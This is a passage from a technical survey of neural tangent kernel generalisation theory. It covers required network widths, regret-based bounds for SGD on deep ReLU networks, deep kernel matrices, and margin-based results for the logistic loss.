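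*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) notes that many papers only assume or prove that the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive, without giving a lower limit. This makes it hard to calculate a numerical width from a requirement stated in terms of λ₀. Marreddy and Liu add that convergence bounds based on λ₀ do not match real training curves. A further objection, that λ₀ tends to zero as the training set grows, is better discussed with the results on classification margins.

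### The cost in width

Theorem 5.1 does not give its polynomial width requirement explicitly, but it can be derived from the error terms in the proof. The strictest term requires a width of order n⁸/(λ₀⁶κ²τ⁴), which becomes n¹⁰/(λ₀⁸τ⁶) when κ is at its limit of λ₀τ/n.

The theorem's conditions are far from those in Arora and colleagues' experiments, which used 10,000 training images and 10,000 neurons. Even with the best possible λ₀ of 1/2, a failure probability of 5% and all constants set to 1, the theorem requires about 10⁵⁰ neurons. It also requires a κ of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, where they used 0.01, and a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁹, where they used 0.001. At the width they used, the limit on how far a single neuron's weight vector can move is at least 800, although a weight vector for an MNIST image starts with a length of about 0.3. The theorem therefore shows that the bound holds for some finite width,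 but it does not explain why the main term followed the trend of the test error in those experiments.

### Minimising the norm in a finite network

Another way to avoid these widths is not to follow gradient descent. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A priori generalization error for two-layer ReLU neural network*, studied the actual non-linear network, with all its weights and biases free to vary. Among all weights with an average squared training error below ε, they chose those closest to the initial weights.

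To bound this distance, they built a comparison network by hand. They wrote the target function as an average over infinitely many ReLU neurons, using its Fourier transform, and drew m neurons at random from it. This network's training error is at most 16γ²/m, where γ is the integral of the size of the target's Fourier transform weighted by squared frequency. A width above 16γ²/ε therefore keeps the training error below ε, whatever the number of examples. For γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that width is 1,600 neurons. The length of the comparison network's weight vector depends only on the target, so the closest solution cannot be far from the initial weights.

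The resulting bound on the expected squared error is ε plus a term of order 1/√n with a very large constant. Suppose γ = 1, the input has ten entries, the initial weights are standard Gaussian before scaling, and the target's value and slope are zero at the origin. The bound then falls below 1 only with about 4 × 10¹¹ examples, although predicting zero everywhere already gives an error of at most 1.

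The step back to the linear model also has a gap. Xu and colleagues initialise the weights of both layers at order 1/√m, which is equivalent to the mean-field scaling, not the lazy one. The closest solution of the non-linear network therefore need not approach the minimum-norm solution of the linearised one as m grows. With the scaling that does lead to lazy training, the squared length of the initial weights grows as √m, and the bound grows with it.

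To extend the bound to networks trained by gradient descent, Xu and colleagues use a theorem from another 2019 paper by Arora's group, which again requires the width to be polynomial in n and 1/λ₀. The modest width of 16γ²/ε therefore applies only to the idealised solution, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find that solution.

### Later reductions in width

Papers on convergence under the squared loss make different assumptions about the data and the initial weights. Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, compared their results on a common benchmark, a two-layer ReLU network with n inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where n is much larger than d. In this setting λ₀ stays above a positive constant, so the dependence on λ₀ drops out of the bounds. The best earlier result for training only the first layer was from Oymak and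 Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, which improved on a result by Song and Yang. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Width required | For n = 10,000 and d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Du, Zhai and colleagues | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Song and Yang | n⁴/d² | 10¹⁰ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n⁴/d³ | 10⁷ |
| Razborov | the larger of n and n⁴/d⁴ | 10⁴ |

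Razborov's improvement comes from counting the switches more finely. A network can leave the lazy regime if many switches occur in total, or if fewer occur but are concentrated on a few inputs. Requiring m > n⁴/d⁴ rules out the first case, and requiring m > n rules out the second. The same widths suffice when both layers train at the same rate.

Fitting arbitrary labels takes at least about as many weights as examples, which here means ten neurons. Razborov's experiments with synthetic data suggest that gradient descent converges even when the network is only slightly larger than this minimum. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi likewise observed that networks fit their training data once the number of weights exceeds the number of examples by a constant factor.

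Smooth activations make the proofs easier. For these activations, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi needed about n² weights, where n is the number of training examples. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to about n^(3/2) with both layers trained, which for 10,000 examples means 10⁶ weights instead of 10⁸. For deep ReLU networks, earlier proofs required every hidden layer to have a width of order n⁸. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) showed that it can be enough for one layer to have width n and the others to have constant width.

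These theorems concern the training error, and most of them do not establish the norm bound. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that the weights stay within a distance of order √n of their initial values. If we put D = c√n into the complexity bound, the main term becomes c√2, which does not shrink as the number of examples n grows. The √n distance covers the worst possible labels. A bound that is smaller for simple labels needs the finer coupling argument, which requires a wider network than convergence does.

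The narrowest networks with a convergence guarantee are outside the lazy regime. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that about log n neurons are enough if the inputs are nearly perpendicular, which random inputs are when d is at least of order n². For 1,000 examples and a failure probability of 5%, 80 neurons suffice, but the inputs need on the order of a million entries. The proof requires only that each example always has at least one active neuron whose outer weight has the same sign as the label, so the kernel need not stay fixed. The initial weights can have any overall scale, as long as each outer weight is at least as large as the length of its neuron's inner weight vector. But the theorem does not identify which exact fit the network reaches, so it gives no bound on the norm or the test error.

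In *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) replaced λ₀ with a margin to obtain both a small required width and a bound on test error for classification with the logistic loss.

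## Deep networks trained by stochastic gradient descent

The norm also bounds the test error of deep networks in which every layer is trained. Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with one new example per step. Their bound closely resembles the two-layer theorem of Arora and colleagues, but their proof does not use Rademacher complexity. In the proof, the norm is the distance from the initial weights to a good solution, and this distance limits the total loss SGD can accumulate during training.

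### The neural tangent random feature class

The network has L layers of weights, W₁ to W_L, and m neurons in each hidden layer:

f(x; θ) = √m · W_L σ(⋯ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)) ⋯).

Inputs have length 1 and labels are ±1. The hidden weights start as independent Gaussians with variance 2/m, and the output weights with variance 1/m. A ReLU halves the mean square of its Gaussian input, and the factor of 2 in the variance compensates, so the vector of neuron outputs keeps a length of about 1 from layer to layer. The network's initial output is then of order one.

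The neural tangent random feature class of radius R contains the linearised networks f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)·δ in which the part of δ in each layer has length at most R/√m. (In the previous section, R was the limit for a single neuron.) Setting δ to zero in every layer but the last gives a random feature model, so the class is richer than those in earlier work that trained only the output weights.

The factor 1/√m reflects a difference in units. In the two-layer network of the earlier sections, the weights and the norm of the gradient features were of order one. Here a typical weight is of order 1/√m, and the gradient for each layer has a norm of order √m. A weight change of norm R/√m therefore changes the output by order R at any width. If we measure weight changes in units of 1/√m, R is directly comparable to the solution norm B. At width m = 10,000, a radius of R = 5 lets each layer move by 0.05,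 while the matrix between two hidden layers has an initial Frobenius norm of about 141.

### Nearly linear outputs and nearly convex losses

Lemma 4.1 of the paper bounds the linearisation error when each layer stays within a distance ω of its initial weights. The error again comes from neurons that switch on or off, and a rough argument bounds their number. The weighted sums in a hidden layer have a typical size of 1/√m, so about tm of them start within t/√m of zero. The others must change by at least t/√m to switch. The change in the whole vector of sums has length about ω, so at most mω²/t² of them can change that much. The two counts are equal when t = ω^(2/3), so about mω^(2/3) neurons can switch, up to factors that depend on L.

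The gradient features change in proportion to ω^(1/3), the square root of the switching fraction. Multiplying this by the gradient's length √m and the distance ω gives a linearisation error of order √m ω^(4/3). At ω = R/√m, this is R^(4/3) m^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as many neurons. The corresponding term in the two-layer proof shrinks faster, as m^(−1/4), because that proof also uses a bound on how far each neuron moves.

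The loss is the cross-entropy ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y f(x; θ). It is a convex function of the output, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. Its slope is at most 1 in size, so a linearisation error of ε can disturb this convexity by at most ε. For any two weight vectors θ and θ′ close enough to θ₀, the loss ℓᵢ on example i then satisfies

ℓᵢ(θ′) ≥ ℓᵢ(θ) + ∇ℓᵢ(θ)·(θ′ − θ) − ε.

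Lemma 4.2 establishes this inequality up to a distance ω of order m^(−3/8) ε^(3/4), which shrinks more slowly with width than the ball's radius, R/√m. The inequality therefore holds throughout the ball if the network is wide enough.

### The regret argument

SGD makes a single pass through the data. At step i it computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on example i and moves from θᵢ₋₁ to θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − ηgᵢ. Let θ* be any fixed weight vector in the ball, and let Dᵢ be the squared distance from θᵢ to θ*. Expanding the square gives

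Dᵢ = Dᵢ₋₁ − 2η gᵢ·(θᵢ₋₁ − θ*) + η²‖gᵢ‖².

By near-convexity, gᵢ·(θᵢ₋₁ − θ*) is at least ℓᵢ(θᵢ₋₁) − ℓᵢ(θ*) − ε. Rearranging,

ℓᵢ(θᵢ₋₁) − ℓᵢ(θ*) ≤ (Dᵢ₋₁ − Dᵢ)/(2η) + η‖gᵢ‖²/2 + ε.

If the network does much worse than θ* on an example, the step must bring it closer to θ*. The squared distance starts at D₀ and cannot fall below zero, so this cannot happen too often. Summing over all n examples cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

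Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θᵢ₋₁) ≤ Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ*) + D₀/(2η) + ηnG²/2 + nε,

where G is the largest gradient length. With L layers, D₀ is at most LR²/m and G² is of order Lm. A step size of order R/(m√n) balances the two middle terms, and each is then of order LR√n. The width has cancelled. Per example, SGD does worse than θ* by at most order LR/√n, plus ε.

In online learning, regret is the difference between an algorithm's total loss and that of a fixed competitor. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) notes that regret bounds often depend on the competitor's norm. For exactly convex losses, the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a similar bound of 1.5 times the product of the largest gradient length, the diameter of the allowed region and √n. That bound holds even if an adversary picks the losses, so this part of the argument needs no assumption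 about where the data come from.

The earlier argument was that a small ball of functions could not match random signs. A small norm also matters because it means SGD starts close to a good solution and can lose only a limited amount before reaching it. For a linearised network whose kernel matrix has equal diagonal entries, the best step size gives a regret of B√(trace K)/n per example, for any convex loss with slope at most 1. This is exactly half the main term of the Rademacher bound, because the regret argument does not compare two samples.

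### From regret to test error

The weights θᵢ₋₁ depend only on the first i − 1 examples, so example i is a new test example for them. The average error along the path therefore estimates the average test error of the weights θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile showed in 2004 that the average test error exceeds this estimate by at most √(2 ln(1/τ)/n) with probability at least 1 − τ. This step is called online-to-batch conversion. If we pick one of the n weight vectors at random, its expected test error is the average test error along the path.

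A wrong sign costs a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the number of errors is at most 1.45 times the total loss. Cao and Gu use a factor of 4. Their Theorem 3.3 states that, with probability at least 1 − τ, the expected misclassification rate is at most

4 × (the smallest average training loss in the class) + O( LR/√n + √(ln(1/τ)/n) ).

A larger radius R lowers the smallest training loss but raises the cost of the distance.

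The theorem requires a width of order n⁷, multiplied by a polynomial in R and L. For 1,000 examples, n⁷ is 10²¹ neurons per layer. The seventh power comes from a pessimistic estimate of how far SGD travels. One step moves a layer by at most order η√m, so n steps in the same direction would move it by order R√(n/m). The loss must still be nearly convex at that distance, with ε of order 1/√n, and this requires

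R√(n/m) ≤ m^(−3/8) n^(−3/8), up to constants and factors of L.

Solving for m gives n⁷. But the regret inequality also limits SGD's distance from θ* at every step. If the total loss of θ* is at most of order √n, this distance is at most of order R√(L/m), and the same calculation gives n³.

*How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) reduced the width requirement much further by showing that the linearisation error can stay constant as n grows, instead of shrinking as 1/√n. A width polynomial in R and L and logarithmic in n is then enough for the same class and the same one-pass algorithm, and the distance term in the error bound falls to order L²R²/n. The width is small only if R is small, and for labels whose norm grows with n it is still polynomial in n.

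### The minimum-norm solution as competitor

Theorem 3.3 does not specify how large R must be. Cao and Gu address this in Corollary 3.10 by using the minimum-norm solution as the competitor θ*. θ* may depend on the training data because the regret inequality holds simultaneously for every θ* in the ball.

Cross-entropy is never exactly zero, so the competitor has to produce outputs large enough to make it small. The loss is at most 1/√n once y f(x) reaches

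A = ln( 1/(exp(1/√n) − 1) ),

which is about half the logarithm of n, or 3.4 for 1,000 examples. The initial outputs may have the wrong sign, so let A′ be the largest of them in absolute value. It is of order √ln(n/τ), and typically about 3 for 1,000 examples. Now take any targets ỹᵢ with ỹᵢyᵢ ≥ 1, which have the right signs and absolute values of at least 1, and find the smallest δ with

φ(xᵢ)·δ = (A + A′) ỹᵢ for every i.

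Adding this to the initial outputs gives yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ A + A′ − A′ = A, so every training loss is at most 1/√n. In units of 1/√m, the length of δ is (A + A′)√(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ), where Θ is the infinite-width kernel matrix of the deep network. The proof allows an extra factor of √2 for finite width. Using this length as R in Theorem 3.3 gives a bound of order

L √(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ / n) + √(ln(1/τ)/n),

with logarithmic factors omitted from the first term. For 1,000 examples, the omitted A + A′ is between 6 and 7. The targets can be the labels themselves, but the bound holds for the best choice, which can have a smaller norm. The condition ỹᵢyᵢ ≥ 1 is a margin condition.

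In classification, the weight change only has to outweigh the initial outputs, whereas in regression it had to cancel them exactly. Outweighing them multiplies the norm by a logarithmic factor instead of adding a separate term.

The factor L can be reduced to √L. It comes from letting every layer move by R/√m, but the minimum-norm solution has a total length of R/√m over all layers, so D₀ is at most R²/m, and a suitable step size gives √L. The Rademacher bound for the linearised network depends on depth in the same way, because the trace of Θ is n(L + 1)/2.

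The corollary also has a small gap, because its step size is proportional to the norm and therefore depends on all n labels. The weights θᵢ₋₁ then depend on example i through the step size, but online-to-batch conversion requires them to be independent of it. Using a grid of radii, each with its own step size, solves the problem and adds little to the bound, as it did for the linear model. Fixing one step size without knowing the norm can loosen the bound more, because the term D₀/(2η) grows with the square of the norm.

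The corollary gives no explicit width because it relies on the limit theorem of Jacot and colleagues. It requires the inverse of the finite kernel matrix to be accurate to about 1/n, which holds if each entry is accurate to about λ₀²/n², where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of Θ. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep ReLU kernel converges at a rate of at least m^(−1/6) over all pairs of inputs. At this rate, the corollary would need a width of order n¹²/λ₀¹². For smooth activations, *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a rate of m^(−1/2), which would reduce the width to order n⁴/λ₀⁴.

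### The deep kernel matrix

The gradient features of a deep network consist of one block per layer, so the kernel is a sum of one term per layer. Let ρ₁ = x·x′, and let ρₗ be the inner product of the two vectors that enter layer l. In the infinite-width limit, each hidden layer turns a value ρ into

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π.

The quantity qₗ = 1 − arccos(ρₗ)/π is twice the probability that a neuron in layer l is on for both inputs. The output layer contributes ρ_L to the kernel, and each earlier layer l contributes half the product of ρₗ and the q-values of layers l to L − 1. When the two inputs are identical, every ρₗ and qₗ is 1, so the output layer contributes 1 and each earlier layer contributes ½.

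With L = 2, Θ = K + S, where K is the matrix for training only the inner weights and S is the contribution of the output weights. S is positive semidefinite, so Θ is at least as large as K and yᵀΘ⁻¹y is at most yᵀK⁻¹y. Any fit that changes only the inner weights is still available when the output weights can change too, so the minimum norm cannot increase. The same bound holds for any kernel that leaves out some of the layers.

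Cao and Gu conclude that their bound is sharper than the one for two-layer networks with fixed outer weights. The larger kernel does give a smaller norm, but it also has a larger trace, and the main term of the linear bound depends on the product of the squared norm and the trace. The table shows both effects for the two inputs 60 degrees apart, with targets of ±1 and an initial output of zero.

| Weights trained | Diagonal entry | Entry at 60° | B², equal labels | B², opposite labels | B² × diagonal, equal | B² × diagonal, opposite |
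|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner layer of two | 0.5 | 0.167 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Both layers of two | 1.5 | 0.776 | 0.88 | 2.76 | 1.32 | 4.14 |
| All layers of five | 3.0 | 1.443 | 0.45 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 3.85 |

Training both layers reduces the norm for both sets of labels. After the correction for scale, however, the norm needed to fit equal labels falls slightly, while the norm needed to fit opposite labels rises. Extra layers therefore improve the bound for some label patterns and worsen it for others.

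### Five layers on MNIST

Cao and Gu evaluated their bounds for a five-layer fully connected network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST. They first computed the smallest training loss in the random feature class for several radii and widths. This loss fell as the radius grew, and wider networks needed a smaller weight change to fit the data.

They then computed √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n) while flipping a growing share of the labels at random. The term was small for the true labels and grew as more labels were flipped. With 50% flipped, when the labels are pure noise, it could exceed 1.

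Most of this curve follows from algebra. If each label flips independently with probability s, the average squared norm is

(1 − 2s)² yᵀΘ⁻¹y + 4s(1 − s) trace Θ⁻¹.

The trace of Θ⁻¹ is the average squared norm for random labels, so the curve must rise whenever fitting the true labels requires a smaller norm than fitting random ones. The informative part of the experiment is the difference between the curve's two ends. The rise is steep at first. With only 10% of labels flipped, the squared norm already includes 36% of its value for random labels.

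The level of the curve is a weaker guide to the actual error. The calculation leaves out the factor L = 5 and the logarithmic factor, which already exceeds 6 for 1,000 examples. Together they multiply the term by at least 30, so the first term of the full bound is below 1 only where the plotted value is below about 0.03. However, using the true labels instead of the best targets can make the plotted value too large. The experiment also does not compare the term with measured test errors.

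### One pass and a random stopping point

The guarantee applies to a network trained in a single pass over the data and stopped at a random step. The network need not fit the training data or be near the minimum-norm solution, which serves only as a point of comparison. In practice, people usually train networks for many passes and use the final weights.

Online-to-batch conversion fails after the first pass because the network has already trained on the examples. For full gradient descent, the companion paper *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) uses Rademacher complexity again. Under the same assumption about how well the classes separate, halving its error bound requires 16 times as much data, compared with four times for one-pass SGD.

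Later results bound the error of the final weights. *Generalization Analysis of Online Stochastic Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Cao, Guo and Shi, 2024) gives error rates for the last step of one-pass SGD in two-layer networks. Zhou and colleagues derived last-step rates for deep ReLU networks with the squared loss, using SGD that draws its examples repeatedly from a fixed training set. If the target function has a finite RKHS norm, the expected squared error exceeds its minimum by at most order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Training can take more than n steps, but it still stops before the network fits the noise.

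The theorem of Zhou and colleagues still requires a very large width. Without assumptions about the kernel's eigenvalues, the number of neurons per layer must be at least of order n^7.5 times the twentieth power of the depth. They also use the doubling trick and keep the output weights fixed, so only the last hidden layer contributes to the kernel and the other terms in Θ do not improve the result.

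Great depth causes a different problem. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) proved in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* that the deep kernel loses almost all information about the inputs as the number of layers grows. With the initial variance of 2/m used here, the kernel value of any two distinct unit-length inputs approaches the same fraction of the diagonal, which is 1/4 by the recursion above. In this limit, any labelling with equally many +1s and −1s needs the same norm, whether the labels are true or random, and the squared norm is proportional to n. The kernel converges slowly, at a rate of order (log L)/L, so a five-layer network is far from this limit.

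In experiments on MNIST by Hayou and colleagues, the linearised network and the original network trained by SGD both learned with 3 layers, and also with 30 layers if the initial variances were well chosen. With 300 layers, the linearised network did no better than guessing under any initialisation, while the original network still learned.

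## Classification margins and faster error rates

A classifier only has to give each output the right sign, not match the labels exactly. The shortest weight change that gives every example a signed score of at least 1 has length 1/γ, where γ is the margin. Theorems based on γ hold for much narrower networks than theorems based on λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, and some give error bounds that fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The γ-based theorems assume noise-free labels. For regression with noisy labels, two papers from June 2026 prove optimal rates for deep networks, but only if training stops long before the network fits the data.

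### The margin is the reciprocal of a norm

When labels are ±1 and the initial output is zero, the signed score of example i is yᵢφ(xᵢ)·δ, which is positive if the linearised network classifies the example correctly. Doubling δ doubles every score without changing any classification, so we fix the length of δ at 1 and define the margin γ as the highest value that the smallest score can reach.

Now look for the shortest δ whose scores are all at least 1. If u is the unit vector with margin γ, then u/γ has scores of at least 1 and length 1/γ. No shorter vector works: dividing a suitable δ by its length gives a unit vector with scores of at least 1/‖δ‖, and this cannot exceed γ. When K is invertible, the same minimum in terms of the kernel matrix is

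1/γ² = the smallest value of ỹᵀK⁻¹ỹ over all targets with ỹᵢyᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

Cao and Gu's bound for deep networks uses this norm. The labels are one choice of targets, so 1/γ is at most B.

For the two inputs at 60 degrees, B and 1/γ are equal. Their square is 3 for equal labels, which gives a margin of 0.577, and 6 for opposite labels, which gives a margin of 0.408. B and 1/γ differ if we add a third input halfway between the first two and give all three the label 1. The minimum-norm solution for the first two inputs already predicts 1.08 at the third. An exact fit must lower this prediction to 1, which raises B² from 3 to 3.06, while 1/γ² stays at 3.

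The complexity bound also applies with 1/γ in place of B. The weight change u/γ has zero ramp loss on the training set, so for the ReLU kernel the main term of its error bound is √(2/n)/γ. With γ = 0.1, this term is below 1 when n is greater than 200.

Ji and Telgarsky also use a dual description of the margin, in which γ is the length of the shortest weighted average of the signed features yᵢφ(xᵢ), with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Every choice of weights therefore gives an upper limit on the margin. Equal weights give γ² ≤ yᵀKy/n², and for random labels the right-hand side averages 1/(2n). Random labels therefore reduce the margin to order 1/√n, and 1/γ² grows in proportion to n, as B² does.

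### Logistic loss has no finite minimum

The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), the cross-entropy of the previous section, is positive at every finite signed score z and falls towards zero as z grows. If the margin is positive, scaling up a separating weight change δ always lowers the training loss, so no finite δ minimises it. Gradient descent on the linearised network therefore makes the weights grow without limit.

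The direction of the weights converges. An example with score z contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^z), so one with a score of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. This ratio increases as the weights grow, so the examples with the smallest scores come to determine the direction. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that for linear models the direction converges to the one with the largest margin. This is also the direction of the shortest δ that gives every example a score of at least 1, so the limit under logistic loss is the counterpart of the minimum-norm solution.

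The length of δ grows slowly. For the two inputs at 60 degrees with opposite labels, symmetry keeps δ in the maximum-margin direction from the start. With very small steps and a loss summed over the two examples, both scores reach 4.57 at time 300, when δ has length 11.2. At time 3,000, the scores are 6.90 and the length is 16.9. In general, reducing the training loss to a small value ε requires δ to have a length of about ln(1/ε)/γ.

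### When lazy training survives

A linearisation is accurate only near the initial weights, and under logistic loss the weights of a fixed-width network eventually leave that region. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) showed that the kernel can also diverge. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) identified two changes to training that keep wide networks with smooth activations in the lazy regime.

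One way to keep the weights near their initial values θ₀ is to add a penalty (ρ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. With very small steps, training never raises the penalised loss, so the penalty cannot exceed the initial loss C₀. The weights therefore stay within √(2C₀/ρ) of θ₀, however long training runs, and a wide enough network is nearly linear in its weights within that distance.

The other is label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability, such as 95% for the correct class and 5% for the wrong one. The loss then has its minimum at a finite score, here ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, so classification becomes regression again. By the earlier result for general losses, gradient descent on the linearised network finds the minimum-norm fit to targets of ±2.94, which has norm 2.94B.

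With either label smoothing or a penalty, the class probabilities given by the network and its linearisation differ by at most order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, at every input and throughout training. Plenk and colleagues tested this with a four-layer network that separates odd from even MNIST digits. The kernel diverged with ordinary labels, while with label smoothing it converged, but to values well away from the initial ones. With a penalty of ρ = 0.01, it hardly changed, even at a fairly small width. They expected the weaker result for label smoothing because their theorem requires a wider network when the loss is flatter around its minimum.

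Stopping after a finite number of steps also keeps the weights close to their initial values, and the margin theorems below rely on this.

### Why margins replaced the smallest eigenvalue

The width that Arora and colleagues' theorem requires grows with a high power of 1/λ₀. Li, Lei and colleagues point out in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), citing Su and Yang, that λ₀ tends to zero as the training set grows. Adding an example never raises λ₀. If the inputs have a fixed number of entries and a continuous distribution, a larger training set also contains closer pairs of inputs, which lower λ₀ whatever their labels.

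Two inputs that are close together reduce the margin γ severely only if their labels differ. In a dataset of only two inputs, one degree apart, the margin is 0.71 if the labels are equal and 0.038 if they are opposite. Adding an exact duplicate of an input with the same label makes λ₀ zero but leaves γ unchanged.

This difference arises because λ₀ covers every possible labelling, whereas γ depends on the actual labels. A positive λ₀ guarantees a margin of at least √(λ₀/n), so a positive margin is the weaker assumption. A margin can also hold for a whole distribution, if a single unit vector gives every possible example a score of at least γ. A training set of any size then has a margin of at least γ.

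Ji and Telgarsky illustrate this with the noisy 2-XOR dataset. Each input has d entries. One of the first two entries is ±1/√(d−1) and the other is zero. The label is 1 if the first entry is nonzero and −1 otherwise. The remaining d − 2 entries are each ±1/√(d−1) at random and do not affect the label. The label equals the quadratic function (d − 1)(x₁² − x₂²). By the power series for the infinite-width ReLU kernel, this function's RKHS norm is at most 3.55(d − 1), so the margin is at least 0.28/(d − 1) over all 2ᵈ possible inputs.

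### What a margin assumption excludes

If labels flip at random with even 1% probability, some inputs can occur with either label, and no weight vector separates the distribution. A training set still has a positive margin under the infinite-width kernel if no two inputs are parallel, but that margin may be tiny. For arbitrary labels, Ji and Telgarsky can guarantee only that γ² is at least θ/(100n³), where θ is the smallest distance between any input and another input or its mirror image. If the margin is this small, 1/(γ²n) grows as n², so a bound of this form is useless.

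The classes must also be some distance apart. The scores of two inputs from opposite classes must differ by at least 2γ, and the distance between their gradient features limits that difference. For the ReLU kernel, a margin of 0.1 requires an angle of at least about 6 degrees between any two inputs with opposite labels. If the classes touch, no margin is possible, even when every label is correct.

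### Logarithmic width for two layers

Ji and Telgarsky train the two-layer ReLU network of the earlier sections with logistic loss. They use a stricter margin, which limits each neuron's block of the separating vector to a length of at most 1/√m. This per-neuron margin, written γ′ here, lies between γ² and γ in the infinite-width limit.

The restriction helps because each neuron's block of the gradient features also has length at most 1/√m. A neuron that switches on or off therefore changes the separating vector's score by at most 1/m. If a fraction s of the neurons switch, the score changes by at most s. In the proof by Arora's group, the corresponding change was of order √s, which is much larger when s is small.

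Their second reduction in the required width comes from the logistic loss, whose slope is never larger in magnitude than the loss. The steps therefore shrink as the loss falls, so the distance any neuron moves depends only logarithmically on the target training loss ε. Earlier proofs used a bound on this distance that grows with the square root of the number of steps, which made the required width polynomial in 1/ε.

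Write S = √(2 ln(4n/τ)) + ln(4/ε). If the margin γ′ holds for the whole distribution and the width is at least 65,536 S²/γ′⁸, then with probability at least 1 − 4τ the error rate is at most

2ε + 16S/(γ′²√n) + 6√(ln(2/τ)/(2n)).

This applies to the weights with the lowest training loss among roughly the first 32S²/(γ′²ηε) steps, where η is the step size.

The required width grows only logarithmically with the number of examples. For γ′ = 1/2 (the largest possible value), ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, it is about 1.9 billion neurons for 1,000 examples and 2.4 billion for a million. These networks are far wider than any in use, but their width is tiny compared with the 10⁵⁰ neurons that the theorem based on λ₀ required for 10,000 examples. The error bound also has large constants, and with the same values it falls below 50% only at about 2.7 million examples. This is partly because the proof adds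 up the limits for individual neurons, so the bound contains 1/γ′² where the linearised network's bound has 1/γ.

The width has to depend on the margin. For noisy 2-XOR data with d ≥ 20, Ji and Telgarsky consider four inputs that share their last d − 2 entries. If the network has at most √(d−2)/4 neurons, then with probability at least 1/2 no weight vector separates the gradient features of these four inputs.

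### From 1/√n to 1/n

If a classifier fixed in advance makes no errors on 1,000 examples, its true error rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how small the observed error is, gives a bound of only 3.9%. The tighter bound is possible because an average of n values typically deviates from its mean by the values' standard deviation divided by √n, and a loss that is rarely far from zero has a small standard deviation.

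Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari proved a version for whole classes of functions in 2010. Let Rad be the largest Rademacher complexity of the class on any n inputs, and G the largest possible loss. For a smooth, non-negative loss, and omitting constants and the failure probability,

test loss − training loss ≤ √(training loss) × [Rad (ln n)^(3/2) + √(G/n)] + Rad² (ln n)³ + G/n.

The earlier theorem multiplied the complexity by the steepest slope of the loss. The slope of a smooth, non-negative loss is at most of order √loss, so it is small where the loss is close to zero. If the training loss is of order 1/n and the complexity is of order 1/√n, every term on the right-hand side of the bound is of order 1/n, apart from logarithms.

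The same inequality applies to the minimum-norm solution with a smooth loss. This solution has zero training loss, so the bound is of order B²/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Those factors can make it larger than the slower bound. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples and B² = 20, the complexity is 0.1. Multiplying its square by (ln n)³ gives 3.3, while the main term in the slower bound is 0.2. With all constants set to 1 and B² still at 20, the faster bound is smaller only above about 100 million examples.

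Ji and Telgarsky noted in 2020 that this inequality would improve their own rate, though with large constants. They obtained the faster rate directly for one-pass SGD, whose error rate, averaged over the training path, is of order 1/(γ′²n), up to logarithmic factors, at a similarly small width. One-pass SGD therefore needs about d² examples to reach a fixed accuracy on noisy 2-XOR data. This matches a lower bound that Wei and colleagues proved in 2018 for every classifier based on the tangent kernel.

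### Deep networks

Ji and Telgarsky's proof uses the fact that doubling the inner weights of a two-layer ReLU network doubles its output, which fails when training changes several layers. For deep ReLU networks, Chen and colleagues instead used the fact that the network is nearly linear in its weights close to their initial values. They showed that, for a fixed margin, full gradient descent also needs a width that grows only logarithmically with n. Their bound for one-pass SGD is polynomial in the depth L, but their bound for full gradient descent is exponential in L because it multiplies the norms of all the weight matrices. The bound for full gradient descent also grows with the square root of the width m.

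Li and colleagues removed both problems for gradient descent on the logistic loss. They wrote the difference between the trained and initial outputs as a sum with one term per layer. Each term contains that layer's weight change and a matrix product whose norm they bounded by order L/√m. The complexity is then of order L³/(γ√n), up to logarithmic factors.

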